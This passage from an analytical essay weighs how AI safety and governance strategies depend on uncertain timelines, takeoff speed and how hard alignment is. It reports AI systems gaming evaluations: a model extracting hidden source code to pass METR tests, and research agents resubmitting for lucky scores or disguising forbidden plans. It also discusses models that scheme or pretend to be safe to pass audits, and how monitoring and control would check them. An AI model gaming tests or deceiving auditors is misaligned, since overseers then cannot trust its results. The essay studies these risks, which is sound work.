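Holding back all the money is also dangerous if the signal might never come. Suppose the foundation instead gives half its money to the all-round plan now and holds the other half until a signal that leaves 50% of the early-focused effect achievable. If returns are proportional to spending, it removes 4.75, 4.5 and 6.5 points in the three worlds. That is slightly worse than the all-round plan in the early world and better in the other two. If the signal fails in the early world, the foundation still removes 2.5 points, whereas it would remove none if it had held back all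 its money and then funded the late-focused plan.

### Dynamic Adaptive Planning

*Dynamic Adaptive Planning* is a method for designing plans that change in this way. It adds a monitoring system and prepared responses to assumption-based planning. The table applies its five design steps to the foundation's late-focused plan, with invented details.

| Step | Example |
|---|---|
| Define success and the constraints | Have 200 recruits working on AI safety before full automation, within a fixed budget |
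| Choose an initial plan and list what it needs to succeed | Recruit students, who must graduate before full automation |
| Strengthen the plan now | Keep a few experienced researchers on contract, and persuade universities to offer shorter courses |
| Choose signposts and triggers | Watch how much AI speeds up AI research, and act if an outside evaluator's estimate passes a stated figure |
| Prepare the responses | Draft contracts that would let the foundation move money from students to experienced staff within a month |

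A signpost is an indicator the planner watches, and a *trigger* is the value at which she acts. Keeping researchers on contract is a hedge against an uncertain weakness in the plan. Persuading universities to shorten courses is a *shaping action*, which makes the weakness less likely to matter. The prepared responses range from small corrections to a full reassessment, which the planner begins when the plan's assumptions no longer hold.

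### Pathways and the Thames

*Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) combines this method with maps of possible sequences of decisions. Planners define success and list the main uncertainties, then look for each action's *tipping point*, the condition beyond which it no longer meets the objective. One flood wall might cope with a sea-level rise of 1 metre and another with 2 metres. Planners can find these limits without agreeing on a forecast, and use scenarios only afterwards to estimate when the sea might reach them.

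Next, they work out which actions could follow one another and draw the routes like lines on a metro map. Some switches between routes are cheap, while others are impossible because of earlier choices. The planners compare the routes by cost and effect, then choose the actions to take at once, the later options to protect and the signals that would prompt a switch. They then carry out the first actions and monitor the signals.

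A signal has to come early enough for planners to complete the next action before the tipping point. It also has to be reliable, which often rules out the measure that planners care about most. Extreme floods are too rare to reveal a trend, so a gradual change in river flow may be a better signal. Planners who wait for an AI disaster before changing course have the same problem.

England's Environment Agency plans this way for the Thames. It checks indicators such as sea-level rise and the condition of flood defences every five years, and updates the whole plan every ten, according to its *Taking an adaptive approach*. The Thames Barrier is a set of movable gates that protect London from high tides. According to Brand and Haigh, it must close no more than 50 times a year on average to leave enough time for maintenance. Higher seas will require more closures, but the agency's *Managing future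 flood risk and Thames Barrier* notes that raising the defences upstream would let the agency leave the gates open for higher tides.

The first full review, described in the agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*, brought the deadline for adapting the upstream defences forward from 2065 to 2050 and the decision on the barrier's long-term future forward from 2050 to 2040. The earlier decision leaves time for planning and approval before construction of the chosen system, which has to be working by 2070. Two options looked best in 2012, but the review found that the costs and benefits of all the options had moved closer together, so the agency is keeping every one open.

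AI planners have much less time between reviews. A foundation that reviewed its plan every five years would miss the early world. If hiring takes nine months and new safety procedures need another year to have an effect, the foundation must start hiring by the end of March 2027 to reduce the risk from full automation at the end of 2028.

### AI signposts in late 2026

METR measures a task's length by how long it takes people, and a model's *time horizon* is the length of task it completes half the time. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) puts the time horizon's doubling time in the original chart at four months. Planners can extrapolate a steady trend, so this measure could in principle give them a year or more of warning.

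In practice, METR's tasks became too easy to measure the best models precisely. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reported an estimated time horizon of 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. At a doubling every four months, that interval covers about 15 months of progress. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* explains that only five of the suite's 228 tasks were designed to take people 16 hours or more. The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 to over 270 hours, depending on how METR treated cheating. In one task, according to METR (2026), the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

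METR published an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks on 20 November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America reports that some capabilities kept growing exponentially, but METR's staff judged that none of the evaluations designed by AI models were useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A company needs this kind of judgment to automate all of its research, so time horizons on easily checked tasks could keep rising for a while before full automation. Nobody knows what time horizon would indicate that full automation is a year away.

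Developers' own measures can give earlier warning because they include unreleased models. Anthropic has its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research organisation Epoch AI designed to combine many benchmark results. The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic's earlier estimate was 1.7, and METR's was higher because it included newer, unreleased models.

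Outsiders learned of this finding in November 2026, 13 months after the acceleration began. With the same delay, a change that began in January 2027 would become public in February 2028, too late for most of the early-focused plan. Epoch's index would probably reveal an acceleration even later, since outsiders can't test models that companies haven't released. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at public models could argue that, apart from one jump, the pace hadn't changed. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) The index is more useful for confirming a trend than for giving early warning that the trend has changed.

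The company's other evidence is weaker or secret. Anthropic's staff estimated in informal polls that its latest model made them up to 12 times as fast. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because staff gave them with little effort and individual gains don't translate directly into faster progress for the company. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR found most useful. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defending the removal, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. His second reason is serious, but the removal means planners have to rely on METR's judgment.

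More frequent checks would shorten the delay. METR (2026) also examined Claude Opus 5.5 before its release to assess whether AI was dramatically accelerating Anthropic's research. It had ten business days for testing, compared with 11 weeks for the later investigation, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary. Repeating this check for every major model could give a rough answer every few months.

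METR has also proposed a measure that doesn't require company secrets. The *expenditure horizon* is the budget at which AI and people produce equal improvement for the same money. Below that budget, AI produces more. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test of the measure on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People spent roughly $2,500 on each 1% gain in speed, while six AI models had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300. A steep rise in expenditure horizons could give warning before research was fully automated, but one contest is too narrow to show how much warning to expect.

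### Whether the evidence arrives in time

Ord thinks the uncertainty about timelines will probably last until the events happen. The opposing view is that evidence is already arriving fast enough to guide plans, and the forecast revisions that followed METR's report support it. Mowshowitz recalls that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz changed his own forecast only slightly, because he thinks people inside the companies had been giving the same warning for months. If he is right, the signal came before November and many planners ignored it.

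The foundation can use evidence that falls far short of settling the date. Evidence that raised the early world's probability from 25% to 50% would justify a switch, because 50% is above both of the foundation's thresholds, 27.5% and 35%. There would still be a 50% chance that automation would come after 2028. Ord's claim is a strong reason not to wait for certainty, but it doesn't rule out acting on partial evidence.

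Partial evidence can also change direction within months. Kokotajlo's published medians moved later and then earlier within about two years, and a planner who followed each revision could lose more by changing plans than she gained. She can avoid this by requiring a margin before she switches. If the foundation starts with the all-round plan and waits until the early world is 40% likely before switching to the early-focused one, it gives up at most 0.4 points compared with switching at 35%.

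### Obstacles to switching

Someone who has spent four years training for a career in 2040 may resist evidence that AI will arrive in 2028. The years already spent shouldn't affect her decision, but the time left to finish should. If she needs six more months to qualify, finishing may still be best, but if she needs three more years, the same evidence may be a good reason to leave.

Institutions also find it hard to change plan. An organisation built to prepare for AI arriving in 2045 has probably hired people who believe in late arrival, signed long contracts and promised its donors slow results. A foundation that funds it is often better placed to respond. If grants making up a quarter of the foundation's spending end each year, it can redirect that money without breaking a promise. That is fast enough if AI arrives late but too slow if it arrives early, so the foundation also needs a reserve.

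Organisations may also resist naming a trigger. Mengesha argues that AI companies prefer ambiguity because fixed triggers limit their managers' choices and weaken their position in negotiations. False alarms create pressure to relax the rules, and indicators turn into occasional check-ins unless someone pays to maintain them. Mengesha also cites experiments on climate cooperation in which groups had to invest together to avoid a disaster. When players didn't know the threshold for disaster, investment collapsed, even among those who wanted to cooperate.

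Once a trigger is met, the people who committed to act on it have a reason to reinterpret it. Anthropic set a threshold of AI speeding up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that by then the company plans to have made its AI harder to steal and to monitor its internal development closely. In August, Anthropic said it didn't believe its models had reached the threshold. METR then estimated that progress was about twice as fast as before, and Cotra, who now works at METR, thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up research but found it hard to say by how much, and promised an analysis from Anthropic.

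This disagreement needn't involve bad faith, because METR's range of 1.3 to 3 includes values on both sides of the threshold of 2. A trigger based on the best estimate would have fired or come very close, while one that required the whole range to be above 2 would not have fired. Planners should therefore specify in advance which figure counts, who will measure it and what happens if the result is unclear. Mengesha suggests that organisations also post bonds, which they would lose if they failed to act on their declared triggers. Somebody independent would still have to decide whether a trigger had fired.

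## The futures that technical safety strategies depend on

A planner can choose useful signposts only if she knows which conditions would make her strategy fail. Research strategies rarely come with a complete list of these, so she usually has to find some herself.

### Finding the bet inside a strategy

Most technical safety strategies depend on when AI R&D is fully automated, how fast takeoff is, how hard alignment is, and whether researchers can get their methods into the leading AI systems. For each condition, a planner can note what the strategy needs and ask what it would still achieve if the condition failed. A condition can fail in either direction. Research meant for 2035 comes too late if full automation arrives in 2028, and may be out of date if it arrives in 2045. A method may be too weak if alignment is very hard, and unnecessary if it is very easy.

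How much a strategy helps when some of its conditions fail can matter as much as its chance of full success. Suppose a strategy removes 10 percentage points of risk if four conditions all hold, and each independently has a 70% chance of holding. All four hold 24% of the time, so the strategy removes 2.4 points on average if it achieves nothing otherwise. If it still removes 3 points when any condition fails, the average is 4.7.

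The planner should also check whether a strategy needs all of its conditions or only one of several. If two independent conditions are each 70% likely, a strategy that needs both works 49% of the time, while a strategy that needs only one works 91% of the time.

### Hobbhahn's plan for 2027

In *What's the short timeline plan?* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research states explicitly which future he is planning for. He imagines a company that expects to build AGI by 2027 and will carry out his plan, but won't accept a delay of more than three months. He assumes no breakthroughs in alignment, no major treaties and no change in the basic design of AI models. His median date for an AI that can replace a top researcher at an AI company is 2027, and he thinks people with later medians should still give such a timeline at least a 10% chance.

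He sets two minimum goals for the company. One is to stop anyone from stealing its model and to stop the model from copying itself outside the company. The other is to ensure that the first AI that greatly speeds up safety research doesn't get away with *scheming*, which means secretly working against its developers. If the company achieves both, he hopes it can use that AI to fit 100 years of human safety research into less than a year.

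Hobbhahn's plan is for one date, but it hedges on whether people will be able to monitor models' reasoning. Today's models do much of their reasoning in words that people can read. If that stays true and the words reflect the real reasons for a model's actions, his main defence is to monitor that reasoning. Otherwise, it is *control*, which means restricting an AI on the assumption that it is scheming, and in each case the other method is the backup. He gives lower priority to fundamental research, such as *interpretability*, the study of what happens inside a model, because he thinks it is too risky to bet on working out the fundamentals first when time is short.

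If AI arrives later than 2027, monitoring and control should still be useful as long as models resemble today's. A field that had followed only this plan would presumably have neglected fundamental research in the meantime, although Hobbhahn does want some of it to continue.

A commenter pointed out that the plan also assumes governments won't react in time. A plan that relied on governments would include demonstrations for officials, preparations for emergencies, and proposals ready for suddenly worried politicians. If governments did intervene, someone who had prepared only Hobbhahn's technical measures would have little to offer them. So far his assumption has held up fairly well. He allowed for mandatory outside audits, which is roughly what Illinois has since passed, but not for bigger American legislation.

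Hobbhahn found an inconsistency in his own plan. He wants companies to keep a model's reasoning readable in high-stakes uses, even at up to five times the running cost. But a company that refuses to wait more than three months may also refuse to pay that much.

### Improving current models inside the companies

In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic argued for doing safety research at a company that builds leading models. It said that many of the most serious problems may appear only in systems close to human level, and that some safety methods work only on large models. It concluded that safety researchers need an organisation that can build such models and prioritises safety. Anthropic acknowledged that this could speed up the arrival of dangerous AI, but thought that staying far behind the leaders would slow vital research.

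Anthropic divided the possibilities for how hard alignment is into three scenarios and described the purpose of its work in each. It didn't claim to know which scenario was correct.

| Scenario | How hard alignment is | Anthropic's role |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Existing methods are already largely sufficient | Bring forward the benefits of AI, reduce everyday harms, perhaps help policymakers with other dangers |
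| Intermediate | Catastrophe is possible, but a large scientific effort can prevent it | Find the risks and spread safe ways to train powerful AI |
| Pessimistic | Essentially unsolvable | Gather evidence that safety methods can't work, and raise the alarm so that others can stop development |

Anthropic called this a portfolio approach, but it expected its research to make the most difference in the intermediate scenario. That fits the logistic model, in which effort matters most when success is neither hopeless nor nearly certain. Its strategy therefore depends mainly on alignment being moderately difficult, with fallback plans in case it is easier or harder.

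The fallback for the pessimistic scenario is much weaker than it looks because, as Anthropic itself noted, the worst cases may look like the best ones until AI is very powerful. A model that is pretending to be safe will pass the same tests as a safe one. Suppose a planner gives a 30% chance that a company's model is pretending. If safe models pass an audit 95% of the time and pretenders pass 80% of the time, a pass lowers her estimate only to about 27%. If interpretability let the auditors catch half of the pretenders, a pass would lower it to about 18%. Anthropic thought that telling the two cases apart was nearly impossible with other approaches and "merely very difficult" with interpretability. It concluded that developers should act as though they might be in a pessimistic scenario until they have enough evidence that they aren't.

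Anthropic's methods have changed since 2023, when it called interpretability a "big, risky bet" and hoped that people might one day check a model much as engineers review computer code. In a later procedure, which Anthropic compares to bumpers that keep a ball on course, interpretability is one of many kinds of audit run in parallel. If an audit finds signs of misalignment, researchers look for the rough cause, return to an earlier point in training and try again. If they keep failing in the same way, they change plans and explain as well as they can why alignment doesn't seem achievable. Anthropic has also begun to use its own models as alignment researchers. In 2023 it didn't consider the systems then available an imminent concern, but it has since withheld one model, Mythos, from the public.

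The audit procedure seems to need a takeoff slow enough for several attempts, although the company doesn't describe it that way. If each new attempt takes two months, a company six months ahead of its rivals has time for three attempts before they catch up. If takeoff is much faster than that, the evidence from the first failed attempt may be the most useful thing left, and only if someone has time to act on it.

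If AI instead takes decades and works differently, the experienced researchers will probably be more useful than their methods, as with the foundation's early-focused plan, though they may have lost access to the leading systems. General lessons about how to test a system that might be deceiving its testers should also remain useful.

### Having AI systems do the research

Some alignment researchers hope to hand over much of their own work to AI. Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that a shortage of human researchers is holding back alignment, because there are far more promising directions than people to pursue them. In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic notes that models already help to build their successors and asks whether they can also speed up alignment research so that it keeps up.

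The strategy of using AI to do safety research assumes that AI becomes good at this work before it becomes too dangerous to rely on. It also seems to require that takeoff leave enough time to use these AI researchers, and that people can tell good results from bad ones.

The best evidence so far is *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), a study from Anthropic and its fellowship programme. In the study, AI agents tried to correct ten known faults in small open models, including deception, giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs, and obeying harmful requests disguised to get past a model's safeguards. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours reading the research literature, proposing and testing training methods, and sharing the results. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on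 one chip. The agents weren't allowed to copy behaviour from a stronger model or use the test questions, and another AI checked their code for violations.

A method's score was the share of the gap it closed between the original model's result and a perfect one. According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. For each of the ten faults, their top method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

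Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, who averaged two and a half years in the field and had up to eight hours each. The ideas covered seven of the faults, and on all seven the best AI method beat the best human one. The AI agents took about six hours on average to do this. Starting them from a human idea didn't improve their results.

The contest was uneven, as Chen and colleagues say. The human researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the AI result was the best of about 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. One of Anthropic's comparisons also makes the difference look larger than it was. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average, compared with an average of 20% for six human proposals. Anthropic says Claude's best method did 20% better than the best human proposal.

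In a test closer to the strategy's aim, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, worked on an early version of Opus 4.8 that hadn't been through most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, Sonnet's best method had closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. But the early version had already had some alignment training, and Sonnet was working to improve scores on the same kind of audit that produced the 65% figure. Sonnet was also only two points below the model it was correcting on the Epoch Capabilities Index (156 against 158), so the result is weak evidence that an AI could align a much more capable successor.

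The study's main limitation is that people already knew how to measure all ten faults. Chen and colleagues warn that the results may not carry over to open-ended research, where flawed human judgment could let an AI's mistakes through. Some dangerous faults have no tests because they are rare or new. Others may appear only when a model works for days, which would make each experiment much slower, and alignment could fall behind capabilities that are easier to measure. The study's original title was *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but the later title limits the claim to well-characterised failures.

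Chen and colleagues suggest that people build the tests, AI agents find promising methods, and people then refine them. The human part could limit the whole project's speed. Suppose AI does its share ten times as fast as people would, and people then do the rest at their usual speed. The whole project goes 5.3 times as fast if AI can do 90% of the work, but only 1.3 times as fast if it can do a quarter. Doing Hobbhahn's century of research in less than a year would require the human share to be below 1%, however fast the AI was.

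The researchers also have to trust what the agents report. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same method hoping for a luckier score, but in some it wrote training data that imitated a test, or disguised a forbidden plan. None of the methods reported in the study came from cheating. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, because the model's bad intentions still tend to show in its written reasoning. It warns that this may not be true of future models. Automated research therefore depends on the same readable reasoning that Hobbhahn wants companies to protect.

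If the strategy fails, what remains depends on how it fails. If AI progress stalled now, the agents would still be cheap help with measurable faults, at about $4 an hour compared with $150 for the human researchers. If takeoff were too fast to use them, the field would still have the tests people had built, but would lack any human research it had put off. The worst case is an AI researcher that deceives its supervisors, because a company might then trust its results and release a dangerous system. These last two outcomes are inferences from how the strategy works.

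### Theory that needs many years

Nesov argues in *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* that foundational theory, such as agent foundations, is worth working on even if AI arrives soon, because AI systems could finish the research later. Without their help, this work would seem to depend on AI arriving late. Hobbhahn calls work on fundamentals a risky bet but partly agrees. He suggests that, on short timelines, it might make sense to do almost nothing but conceptual work and write 100 project proposals for AI to carry out, though he hadn't thought this through.

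The value of theory also depends on how hard alignment is. Theory is most valuable if testing and correcting current models won't be enough but a better understanding would be. Nesov doesn't state this condition, but it follows from the work's purpose. If current methods are sufficient, theory will have added little to safety. If nobody can align a far more capable AI, theory might at best help show why, which would support the case for stopping.

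Anthropic also warned in 2023 that people who reason without experiments can easily spend years on problems that never arise, because there are so many possible AI systems and ways for them to fail. Theorists can reduce this risk, but not eliminate it, by working on questions that matter for many kinds of AI. They need less access to AI companies during their research than other safety researchers do, but their work only helps if someone who builds advanced AI eventually uses it.

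Funding both theory and automated research is less of a hedge than it seems. If AI arrives early, both will depend on capable AI systems that people can trust to do research, so both would fail if those systems were untrustworthy.

### Greenblatt's plans A to D

In a 2025 post, Ryan Greenblatt outlined plans for different levels of political will, meaning how hard companies and governments are trying to prevent an AI takeover. Plan D is for something like today's world, where perhaps ten people inside each company are trying to get safety measures adopted. In Plan C, the leading company is willing to use much of its lead to work on safety, and in Plan B, the US government helps to gain time. Plan A relies on a strong, properly enforced international agreement to slow AI down. Greenblatt tentatively put the risk of takeover at about 45% under Plan D and 7% under Plan A.

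These figures can be used to compare technical research with building political will. A method that removed a tenth of the remaining risk would lower it by 4.5 percentage points under Plan D but only 0.7 under Plan A. A campaign that moved one percentage point of probability from Plan D to Plan A would lower the overall risk by 0.38 points. If Plan D were otherwise certain, technical work could achieve the same reduction by removing slightly less than 1% of the risk under that plan. The calculation attributes the whole difference between 45% and 7% to political will, so it would overstate the campaign's benefit if worlds with strong political will were also safer for other reasons.

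Anthropic divides futures by how hard alignment is. Nobody can change that, so a planner who is unsure about it should look for evidence and keep several methods ready. Greenblatt divides them by political will, which people can change and which can rise suddenly after an accident, so a planner also needs proposals that governments could use at short notice. Both divisions matter in Anthropic's pessimistic scenario, because a warning that alignment is impossible achieves little in a world like Plan D, where hardly anyone with power is prepared to act on it.

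Political will can also fade after a plan has begun. *AI 2040: Plan A*, which lists Greenblatt as an author (Tremlett 2026, in *AI 2040*), calls for the United States and China to cooperate on a temporary pause, according to Semafor. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* objects that the agreement could be too fragile to last, because presidents change and public support may wane.

A slowdown is another way theorists could get enough time. Their work could prove useful if AI arrives late, if governments delay it, or if trustworthy AI researchers finish the research. If each of these had an independent 25% chance, the chance that at least one happens would be about 58%. The theory would still have to be correct and relevant, but judging its prospects only by the chance that AI arrives late would be too pessimistic.

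The table brings together the three research strategies and Hobbhahn's plan. "Inferred" marks what their proponents neither say nor plainly imply.

| Strategy | Assumed future | Result if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Improving current models inside the companies | Alignment is hard but solvable, and the company stays near the lead. Inferred: audits expose problems in time to retrain | If alignment is easy, earlier benefits from AI. If it is unsolvable, evidence for stopping, provided the failures are visible. Inferred: if a different kind of AI arrives late, mainly experienced people |
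| Having AI systems do the research | AI can do useful safety research before it is too dangerous to rely on. Inferred: takeoff is slow enough, and people can check the results | If some faults can't be measured, progress only on those that can. Inferred: tests but little else if takeoff is too fast, and false confidence if the AI deceives people |
| Theory that needs many years | AI arrives late, or AI researchers can finish the work. Inferred: current methods aren't enough, but better theory would be | Inferred: trained people and perhaps some clearer questions, but little direct protection |
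| Hobbhahn's plan | AI can replace top researchers by 2027, with no breakthroughs, major treaties or long pauses | Inferred: monitoring and control remain useful if similar AI arrives later, but fundamental research has fallen behind and governments have no plan to follow |

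## The futures that governance strategies depend on

A safety method protects people only if AI companies have the time and a reason to use it, and both depend partly on governments. Five strategies for governments have prominent backers: an international halt, a coordinated slowdown, keeping careful developers or democracies in the lead, deterrence between states, and resilience. Like technical strategies, they depend on timelines and takeoff, but political will and who leads in AI matter more.

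### Halting or slowing development

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works, wants an international halt to the development of *superintelligence*, meaning AI far more capable than people. If nobody yet knows how to make such a system safe, even a careful developer would fail, so the case for a halt hardly depends on which developer is ahead. But a halt needs strong political will in every country that could build superintelligence.

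A halt is also easier to enforce while few developers are capable of breaking it. Suppose each one independently has a 95% chance of obeying. With five developers, the chance that all of them obey is 77%, and with 20 it is only 36%. Inspections would raise these figures, but cheaper chips and better training methods keep increasing the number of developers to inspect. A halt in 2027 would involve few developers but leave almost no time for negotiation, while waiting until 2040 would allow plenty of time but leave many more developers to monitor.

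Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls a halt infeasible and undesirable in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He argues that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. His first reason applies mainly to a halt that excludes some countries. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, therefore wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone. Mowshowitz also finds no explanation of why Amodei thinks companies can build AI safely, or why Anthropic would notice if they couldn't.

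If Amodei is right about safety, a halt would delay new medicines and other benefits for little gain, and a state that secretly broke the agreement could overtake those that kept it.

Amodei wants to slow AI down instead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he proposed three steps. First, AI companies would admit *embedded evaluators*, outsiders with much the same access as employees. Second, companies in democracies would coordinate on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

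He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous AI. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, so he believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. This reasoning assumes that critical capabilities are close and will appear in systems much like today's. If they are 20 years away and need a different design, many of the lessons won't apply.

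The most specific part of the plan is a waiting period. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* explains that a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to advance the next one. Safety work would be exempt, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. If a company needs 180 days of work to build each new model, a 90-day wait makes that 270 days, or 1.5 times as long. If AI later cuts the work to 30 days, the same wait makes it 120 days, or four times as long. The rule therefore has the largest proportional effect when takeoff is fast. The company could shorten the delay by continuing to work with its older models during the wait.

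The plan also depends on how far behind China is. Amodei thinks American models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He wants an extra year or two, so if the United States slowed down by that much and China didn't, the lead would be gone by the end of it. The plan works only if China slows down too or something else holds it back. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei supports restrictions on selling China advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and measures against copying American models. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei's estimate, especially if the worry is that China would push the frontier forward by itself. To the extent that Chinese developers follow American ones, an American slowdown would slow both.

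Some critics distrust the people who would control the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry regulate itself, and notes that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown that kept the companies in their present order would benefit Anthropic. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, is quoted by Freedom Bunker as objecting that the regulator would be a single point of failure, because Amodei has no plan for restraining officials once they can shut AI down. Amodei has since answered part of Karpf's objection by saying that self-regulation isn't enough and that compliance should be compulsory. He also wants federal law to set a minimum standard and let states go further, so that a weak federal regulator wouldn't be the only protection.

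### Keeping a lead

One version of this strategy relies on a careful company being at or near the front. Amodei calls Anthropic's version a "Race to the Top", in which good safety practices help a company recruit staff and win customers, so its competitors copy those practices. He asks new employees who chose Anthropic for one of its practices to tell the companies they turned down why. He says the strategy works best for the leading company but admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz replies that a company can promote good practices from second place, and he considers even Anthropic's practices woefully inadequate.

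The figures from the earlier example of a campaign to slow AI down give a rough measure of this tension. In that example, moving 10 percentage points of probability from the late world to the early one raises the overall risk by 1 point. Suppose Anthropic lowers the risk by 2 points in every world by being first instead of second. The extra competition it creates would cancel that benefit if it moved 20 points of probability from the late world to the early one.

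The other version concerns countries. *AI as Normal Technology*, discussed below, argues that people can control AI as they have controlled earlier technologies. A reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, argues that AI is different, so the United States and the wider West must keep control of AI's direction and not slow their defences while adversaries improve their weapons.

Both versions fit early worlds best. Forethought expects the United States and China to be about equally likely to lead by 2045, and today's leading company may no longer exist by then. Both also assume that the leader would use its lead well. In Greenblatt's Plan C, for example, the leading company spends much of its lead on safety. If the leader doesn't use its lead well, the strategy will have sped up the race and may have given a few people enormous power.

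Taylor's estimates for 2027 illustrate this for countries. She put the risk of extreme concentration of power at about 50% if China gained a decisive advantage and 22% if the United States did. Her total implies almost no such risk if neither dominates. A policy that makes American dominance more likely therefore reduces this risk by about 28 points in cases where China would otherwise have dominated, and raises it by about 22 points where nobody would have. On these figures, the policy reduces the risk overall only if more than about 44% of the added probability of American dominance comes from preventing Chinese dominance.

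### Deterrence between states

Supporters of deterrence expect states to sabotage any rival that tries to dominate the world with AI, using methods that range from covert cyberattacks to military strikes on data centres. They call this *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and they think it already describes the position of the leading AI powers. They would combine deterrence with efforts to keep dangerous AI away from rogue actors and to strengthen each state's economy and armed forces.

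The threat can work only if states can recognise a bid for dominance, reach the systems involved and act in time. A takeoff that depends on better software inside one company would be hard to see from outside. The public learned in November 2026 that progress at Anthropic had accelerated 13 months earlier. A foreign intelligence service might have known sooner, but if takeoff lasts only a few months, even a short delay could be too long.

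A state could also attack too readily. Suppose it considers war half as bad as being dominated, and thinks sabotage carries a 10% risk of war. If sabotage always works, it is worthwhile when the rival's project has more than a 5% chance of achieving dominance. If sabotage works half the time, the threshold is 10%. A government that overestimates AI could easily conclude that an ordinary commercial project exceeds these thresholds, and start a war over an advantage that would never have been decisive.

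Deterrence and pursuing a lead also interfere with each other, because a country that pulls further ahead gives its rivals more reason to sabotage it. The leading country may respond by hiding and protecting its data centres, which makes an agreement to slow down harder to verify.

### Resilience

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take a much less dramatic view. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. The benefits of electric power did not appear in productivity statistics until nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, partly because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise work. Safety concerns slow adoption further where mistakes have serious consequences. One tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of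 cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea of a fast takeoff, and they think AI's benefits and risks both come mainly from its deployment, not its development.

Like Jackson, they recommend resilience, and they divide the measures into four groups:

| Group | Examples | Effect if AI becomes superintelligent |
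|---|---|---|
| Protecting society in general | A free press, fair labour markets | Still useful |
| Building the capacity to respond | Research on AI risks, transparency rules, technical expertise in government | Still useful |
| Specific defences | Early warning systems, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers | Still useful |
| Spreading AI and its control widely | Open release of models, competition, several regulators | May make AI harder to control |

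Narayanan and Kapoor call the first three groups "no regret" policies, a broader set than Clark's list. People who disagree completely about AI's future could support all three. But Narayanan and Kapoor think drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology. Resilience therefore looks like the robust choice when experts can't agree. The pair would also pursue the fourth group cautiously for now, while preparing governments to change course.

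In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project rejects the forecast behind this argument. It predicts that AI will start improving itself within 2 to 10 years and become capable enough to make the limits Narayanan and Kapoor describe irrelevant. Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument about slow economic change holds however fast AI methods improve. Their reply is reasonable about the economy, but an AI takeover might not require businesses to adopt AI first.

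Resilience also depends on people surviving a disaster with enough control to recover. Suppose each year brings several ordinary AI accidents and a 1% chance of a disaster that nobody can undo. Over 20 years, the chance of at least one such disaster is 18%. If resilience halves the damage from ordinary accidents but does nothing about irreversible disasters, that chance is still 18%. A measure that halved the yearly chance would lower the 20-year chance to about 10%. Early warnings and research may well prevent some irreversible disasters, so resilience needn't be this ineffective.

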